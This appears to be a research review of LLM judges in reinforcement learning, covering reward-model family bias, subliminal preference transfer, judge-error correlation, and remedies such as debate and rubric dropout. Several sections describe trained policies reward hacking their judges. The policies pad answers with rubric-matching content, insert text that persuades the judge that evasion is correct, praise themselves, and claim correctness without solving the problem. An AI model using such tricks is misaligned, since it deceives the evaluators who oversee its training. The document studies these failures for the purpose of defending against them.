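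To test whether preference data could remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed from the start of training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

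That threshold doesn't seem to apply generally. Reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

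These results give some support to mixing families, since a Llama judge and a Gemma judge would partly offset each other on this dimension. Pairing Gemma with Qwen would not have this effect, because both lean toward communion. The main evidence comes from one-word answers. Christian and colleagues also trained no policy, so the claim that a policy would pick up these leanings still depends on the amplification formula. They studied trained reward models rather than prompted judges. Prompted judges are usually instruction-tuned models, which showed the same split in their word probabilities, but a rubric may reduce its effect on the score.

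### Visible and hidden preferences

A leaning toward communion is a visible preference, because someone who read enough of the policy's answers could notice it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found another visible preference in reward models that score an answer higher or lower depending on how closely its style resembles a particular language model's. Visible preferences can pass to any policy that can produce the favoured feature, whatever its base model. A judge from another family helps if it doesn't share the preference.

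A hidden preference leaves no trace that a reader could recognise. The idea comes from work on subliminal learning, described on Anthropic's alignment blog. In that work, a teacher model with a favourite animal writes lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on the lists comes to favour the same animal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed such traits to each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint, or saved set of parameters. The student in those experiments learned to imitate the teacher's text, whereas in RL it receives only scores for its own text. Two studies from 2026 tested whether scores can also pass on a hidden preference.

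### A favourite animal passed on through labels

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge had a system prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation, the researchers computed how much more probable this prompt made the text than a neutral prompt did:

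$$\Delta s_{ij}=\log p_{\text{judge}}(c_{ij}\mid \text{biased prompt})-\log p_{\text{judge}}(c_{ij}\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

The continuation $c_{ij}$ with the highest value became the preferred answer to prompt $i$, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The student then trained on these pairs, so the only information it got from each pair was which of two number lists the judge preferred.

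The study had two controls. One student trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and another trained on the choices of a judge given only the neutral prompt. The researchers then asked each student to choose its favourite animal from a list of five. The table gives the results for DPO, with shifts in points on the study's preference scale.

| Judge's animal | Shift from control, normal labels | Shift from control, swapped labels | Questions on which the normal student favoured the animal more than the swapped one |
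|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 52% |

The opposite shifts for cats and lions are good evidence that the labels carried the preference, but the panda result shows almost no effect. Training students to imitate the preferred lists gave smaller gaps between the normal and swapped students, of 1.2 to 2.3 points, though in the expected direction for all three animals. A second round of labelling and training widened these gaps but narrowed the DPO gaps.

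Subtracting the neutral score removes everything about the judge except its preference for the animal, which makes the result an unusually clean measure of that preference. Magistrali and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary judge, asking the model to choose which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, the student trained on its choices favoured the animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, where 50% would indicate no effect. Judges whose bias came from fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

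### A favourite animal passed on through GRPO

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the same idea in live RL. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and in the main experiment the judge was a copy of the student's model, given a favourite animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, under rules that kept out the animals' names. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to each list, and GRPO compared lists in groups of eight for 80 steps, with a KL weight of 0.04.

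A student's taste in animals can drift during RL for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts, one under a judge that loved elephants, for example, and the other under a judge that loved tigers. Their preference margin $B$ is the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 test items. Transfer after $t$ steps is half the difference between the two students' changes:

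$$S_t=\tfrac12\left[(B_{T,t}-B_{T,0})-(B_{E,t}-B_{E,0})\right]$$

The subscripts $T$ and $E$ mark the students whose judges favoured the first and second animal. Any drift common to both students cancels.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of giving the judge a favourite animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed a check on whether the starting model could write valid lists. The other 46 each had 8 to 28 pairs of runs, and 18 of them showed statistically established transfer, always toward the judge's favourite. Six of those 18 used lists containing only numbers.

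The effects were small. In the established cases, $S$ ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08, so the relative probability of the two names differed by about 2% to 18% between the paired students.

An experiment by Kim and Choi strengthens the causal case. In two of the combinations, they scored every list with both judges and removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. This eliminated transfer, which fell by 0.107 in one combination and 0.084 in the other, even though the policies moved as far from their starting point as before.

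When the student was trained on invented words, the preference passed through spelling, because judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With number lists, it passed through the size of the numbers, because a judge's animal changed whether it favoured larger or smaller ones. For the preference to transfer, the judge must also favour lists whose reinforcement happens to raise the probability of the animal's name in that particular student. Kim and Choi call this alignment absorption, and it predicted part of the variation in transfer.

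Most of the change did not appear in the answers the students gave. The researchers measured the preference margin, then the probability of complete answers, and then which animals the students named when they generated answers freely. The 18 established results are changes in the margin. The researchers sampled answers in 12 combinations, and the students' choice of animal changed in only two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for testing several combinations.

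Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs of runs for each of 12 combinations. By the last step, they had established transfer in six combinations, but in two of those the students moved away from the judge's preference. In three combinations, all with Qwen students, the students' implied choices moved toward the judge's preference by at most about one percentage point. Judges can therefore pass on hidden preferences other than a taste in animals, but these experiments do not show a large change in conduct.

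### Does the judge need the same base model?

If hidden transfer works only between copies of the same model, a judge from another family would block it. Kim and Choi tested this by having Qwen judge the Llama student and Llama judge the Qwen student. None of the 46 combinations showed established transfer. The pooled effect fell from 0.016 to 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005, so a small effect remains possible.

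The other family's judges' favourite animals still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 combinations, but these judges favoured different lists. The effect of a judge's animal on each list's score had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the pattern from the student's own model. RL therefore reinforced lists that had little to do with the student's own associations with the animal.

Using a larger judge from the student's family had the same result. Kim and Choi chose eight combinations with established transfer and replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model, once from the student's family and once from the other family. None of the 16 tests showed established transfer. In these experiments, transfer depended on whether the judge and student were the same model. A judge from another family would block this route, but a larger judge from the student's own family might block it too.

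Magistrali and colleagues left testing different base models to future work. In other experiments, the student learned from existing text rather than from live scores, and their results conflict on whether traits pass between model families.

| Work | What the student learned from | Result with a different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Choi | live scores for its own lists | no established transfer in 46 combinations |
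| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | number lists from a teacher | none between OLMo and Qwen, in either direction |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | a million number lists from a Qwen teacher | Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, against 57–80% for a Qwen student |
| Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* | selected pairs of ordinary answers | transfer across families |

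The last result is the strongest evidence that hidden transfer can happen even when the judge comes from another family. Aden-Ali and colleagues started with an ordinary preference dataset and gave a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. They measured how much the prompt increased the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest increases. A student trained on this subset began answering in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. They attribute this to slight correlations between each pair and the trait, which add up because thousands of them point in the same direction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses the same selection method and also describes its effects as transferring to different student models.

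Ordinary language probably has more features than number lists do that all model families treat alike. Kim and Choi found a hint of this in their invented words, where judges from both families shared a cue, the letters of an animal's name. LLM judges also score ordinary language in practice, so experiments with number lists may overstate the barrier between families. On the other hand, Aden-Ali and colleagues searched a large dataset for the pairs that best carried one trait, which no ordinary judge does. Nobody has yet tested a live judge from another family on ordinary answers with a hidden trait.

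### Judges without a planted preference

Both studies of hidden transfer planted a strong preference in the judge and then looked for it in the student. Neither shows that an ordinary Qwen or Llama judge, told to grade helpfulness, passes on a hidden trait of its own. The students also wrote meaningless lists, which had no real quality to reward. In a normal run, differences in correctness and clarity would account for much of the score and could outweigh a faint preference.

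The form of the reward also affects whether a preference transfers. Kim and Choi used the judge's exact log-probabilities, in which the planted preference accounted for only a few percent of the variation. The preference still transferred when they replaced the eight scores in each group with their ranks, so the order alone can transmit it. But a judge that writes a whole number from 0 to 9 will give many answers the same score, which would probably erase much of such a fine ordering. Magistrali and colleagues got weak results from a judge that chose between lists, which is consistent with this.

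The paired design also limits what the experiment can show about family bias. Subtracting one student's change from the other's removes the effect of whatever their judges have in common, including any preference that comes from the underlying Llama or Qwen model. In most combinations, both students' preference margins moved in the same direction and differed mainly in how far. Much of that shared movement came from learning the list format and drifting toward typical outputs, but it would also include any effect of the base model's own preferences, and the experiment could not separate these causes.

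## What happens when a policy is trained against a single judge?

In the experiments on hidden preferences, researchers planted a bias in the judge. Runs with ordinary judges show a more common problem, reward hacking. To detect it, researchers need a measure of quality that is not used in the reward. Some use an answer key, and others use a stronger judge or a panel.

### The same policy under a weak and a strong judge

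In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, and the other settings stayed the same. During training, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward.

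Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, where it gave a pass and the panel gave a fail on about 20% of all criteria.

To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to pass. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

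$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in A_t\cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. The set $A_t$ contains the criteria, across all test prompts, that the training judge passes at checkpoint $t$ but failed at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The set $B_t$ contains the criteria that all three panel members reject at checkpoint $t$. If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

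| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen policies, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

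The increase in the exploitation rate may overstate how much the hacking grew. A judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and once the policy stops improving, these reversals make up a larger share of the newly passed criteria. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge also declined on HealthBench, where its score peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed near that level. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the HealthBench responses, and each configuration was run only once.

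The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B passed, although requiring a unanimous rejection makes this less likely. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails, was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, compared with 79.4 to 81.3 for the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5.

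Both training judges come from OpenAI, so the experiment varies the judge's strength but not its family. Apart from the panel members, the researchers considered only one judge from another developer, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It passed 37% of medical criteria against the panel's verdict, and they did not train with it. We don't know whether an equally accurate judge from another family would have led the policy to exploit different errors.

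Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They generated answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, this gap stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it didn't provide the same warning.

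### A flawed rubric misleads the whole panel

The stronger judge prevented much of the reward hacking, but the policy trained against it still learned to write answers that looked good mainly by the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

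On scales from 1 to 7, these rubric-free judges scored the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. The direction of each change was the same for all three judges.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became 2.8 times as long.

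The size of the rubric-free preference depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and mark down long lists containing several errors, the faults these rubrics encourage. The judges were also models, not physicians. The rise in HealthBench scores seems to conflict with this preference, but about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of content, so it may have the same weakness.

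Using a panel of judges as the reward would not have solved this problem. Models from three families favoured the trained policy when they applied the rubric, but favoured the original policy without it.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is harder to exploit. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge, whose scores stood in for true quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, then used them as judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B policies. Some judges gave a score directly, while others had also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

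Every judge that scored directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the training judge rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the hacking.

The results looked much better with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and instead added text that led the judge to treat avoiding the request as the right response. They saw this consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected, and the gold judge still failed to detect it after they rewrote its instructions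 to warn against it.

The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts. High scores from this judge therefore did not show that the answers were good.

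Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers was also a poor predictor of the outcome of training. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 when two raters always agree.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's score from gold judge late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, direct score | 87.8 | low |
| Qwen3 14B, direct score with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
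| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, no imitation of the gold judge's thinking | 85.1 | low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | high, through the exploit |

The judges in the last two rows agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's thinking produced a policy that could fool the gold judge. A judge that learns from another model's reasoning may pick up some of that model's weaknesses. GPT-4.1, like the gold judge, comes from OpenAI, so the exploit may have spread among related judges rather than across unrelated families. Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, would have been a better test of whether the exploit spreads across families, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable.

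### Checking the judge with another family

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different family, graded the same answers every 20 steps. The test prompts came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a set of questions about scholarly research.

In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave a pass and Claude a fail on 41.5% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on 2.5%. On the science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

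A constant difference in strictness between two judges cannot make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's errors could have changed as the policy's answers changed, but late in training the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit, which is consistent with a real decline. The comparison also changes model family and strength together, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and costs 20 times as much.

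Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers in a GRPO group. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns nothing from it on the steps when that criterion is missing. Suppose each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out. An answer's score relative to its group is

$$u_i=\sum_k m_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$$

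where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if not, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s result on that criterion minus the group's average. Over many random choices,

$$\mathbb E[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

On average, dropout shrinks every relative score by the same factor, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

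The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, in percent.

| Share of rubric left out | Medical peak | Medical average, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. Even with half of each rubric left out, the science score fell 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Leaving out 60% produced a slightly worse medical result than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

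Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one copy leaves another in place. Dropping similar criteria together raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither version of dropout needs extra calls to the judge, so it takes much less compute than adding judges. But nearly every configuration had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Giving the judge a critic

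Another remedy is to help the judge find mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a weaker model from the same family and did not see the correct answers. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. If a solution earned reward $r$, the critic earned $1-r$.

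Without the critic, the judge's reward rose while accuracy peaked and then declined. Averaging eight separate verdicts from the judge on each answer did not prevent this reward hacking. Averaging reduces the judge's random errors but leaves its systematic ones.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

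$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx0.45$$

That is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak under debate, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, because they used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training does not explain the higher peak, though.

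Debate gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. A critic with no length limit won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may also have prevented some useful criticism. Even with the limits, critics used emphatic formatting and exaggerated claims to sway the judge.

In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained directly against an LLM judge learned to hack it. They hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. A panel whose members never change is also a fixed source of reward, so if the hypothesis is right, such a panel may delay hacking but will not stop it.

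### What predicts hacking?

One possible predictor is the judge's strength. Another is how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's, because a more capable policy can make mistakes the judge cannot detect. Stronger judges did better in most of the experiments above, but a stronger judge also narrows the gap, so those results don't separate the two explanations.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against judges of several sizes and families. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. The main measure is the fooled fraction:

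$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that rate before RL. The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before RL, and 1 if it accepts them all. The next table gives results for the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured before RL.

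| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge, which is from the policy's own family, was the hardest to fool. This is evidence against a simple rule that a policy exploits judges from its own family more easily than judges from other families, although the Qwen judge was also the most accurate. Accuracy does not fully explain the differences between judges, because the policy fooled Qwen2.5 3B more than Llama 3.1 8B even though the two had almost the same AUC.

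Wang tested the effect of the gap between judge and policy by comparing the smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter one. The judge's advantage over the policy was greater in the first pairing, so if the gap determines how soon hacking comes, it should not have come sooner there, but it came 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Twelve combinations are too few to establish that AUC is the better predictor. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the experiment hardly tests a weak judge supervising a much stronger policy.

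None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any checkpoint. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges at least partly explain its lack of progress. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

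A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which of its errors a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compared answers with a reference but sometimes accepted text with no solution in it, such as a bare claim to be correct. They sorted this kind of text into 14 patterns and gave each an exposure score before RL began:

$$\text{exposure}=n\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

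Here $n$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the fraction of answers in which the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the fraction of those answers that the judge accepts. With $n = 256$, $\hat p = 4\%$ and FPR = 60%, the pattern would receive about six rewards per step.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different orders, and the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first every time. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. One judge was more accurate than the model it came from (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs and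 the original model in only one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When few answers in a GRPO group earn a reward, each one that does gets a large advantage. In a group of eight with a share $q$ accepted, that advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

which came to between 1.7 and 2.0 on hard problems under the vulnerable judges and between 0.7 and 0.8 on easy ones. A hard problem therefore makes a successful trick more valuable to the policy.

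These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy that Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught to produce the patterns. Before this teaching, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in the three control runs without the teaching, it exploited none of them. The audit also works only for flaws that someone already knows to look for.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the policy's existing habits affect how soon it exploits a judge's bias. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself or particular words. The policy began to exploit this bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings, and never did in the other two. It tended to do so sooner when the feature already appeared often in good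 answers, because ordinary training for good answers then reinforced the feature too.

There is more evidence that exploitation depends on the judge's strength and its particular errors than on the gap between policy and judge. A stronger judge generally gives the policy less to exploit. Which flaw a policy finds first depends on which of the answers the judge wrongly accepts it already produces.

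### Which failures would another judge catch?

The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied often work on only one judge, and another model from the same family may reject them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Further training can also create such flaws in a judge. The more accurate judge, which policies exploited in all three runs, accepted two of the patterns much more often than the model it was trained from.

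Fluent wrong answers are harder to catch. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge worked little or no better on Llama than ordinary wrong answers (the fooled fraction was 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other), but Llama accepted about half of the ordinary ones. Those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges worked better, with fractions between 0.07 and 0.36, although some were correct answers that the grading program had misread. A second judge from another family would have removed some of the advantage of hacking the first, but would still have accepted many wrong answers.

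Many judges may apply rubrics carelessly. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that a training judge had passed and the whole panel had rejected. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 35% it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but imprecise point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the weakness is general, but both judges come from OpenAI. The method would also miss any error that even one of the three panel members shares with the training judge.

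Some exploits survive a change of judge because the new judge rewards the same thing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The Llama policy that exploited both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 is a more extreme case. In both cases, another LLM judge rewarded a failure that human readers or an exact check of the instructions exposed.

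## How independent are judges from different families, and what does averaging remove?

Adding a second judge improves the reward only where its errors differ from the first judge's. If both judges overrate the same answers, their average score will overrate them too, even if the judges come from different model families. The value of a cross-family panel therefore depends on how correlated its judges' errors are, which researchers can estimate.

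### The effective number of judges

Suppose $J$ judges score an answer, and judge $j$'s score differs from the answer's true quality by an error $e_j$. The errors average zero, each has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. To get the variance of the panel's average error, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by $J^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

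Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The correlated panel is therefore worth

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Survey statisticians apply the same correction, which they owe to Leslie Kish, when they interview several people from one neighbourhood whose answers tend to be alike.

$J_{\text{eff}}$ equals $J$ when the correlation is zero and 1 when it is perfect. For any positive correlation $\rho$, it cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

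### How correlated are real judges?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

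All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Little of the correlation arises because some pairs are harder for every judge. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, the mean correlation fell to 0.060.

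The judges were no more independent on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers, a task closer to scoring a policy. Together, they were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges on that benchmark.

Whether two judges came from the same family made little difference to how correlated they were. On the sentence pairs, the two same-family pairs of judges, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent judges, less than the original nine had been worth. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

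*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. It gave seven models from different families three prompts each, and had the resulting 21 configurations check whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour and material. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The mean correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent judges.

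The within-family figure compares one model with itself under different prompts, so it probably overstates the correlation between two different models from one developer. The reference labels also depended partly on the panel. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted a label because the panel's majority agreed with the process that generated it, and an expert audited only 400 of these labels. Any mistake the panel shared with that process would count as correct, so the true correlations may be higher.

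*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of using a different model from that of using a different family, though its models solved problems instead of judging answers. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the reduction came from switching to a different model, even one in the same family.

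### What three judges are worth

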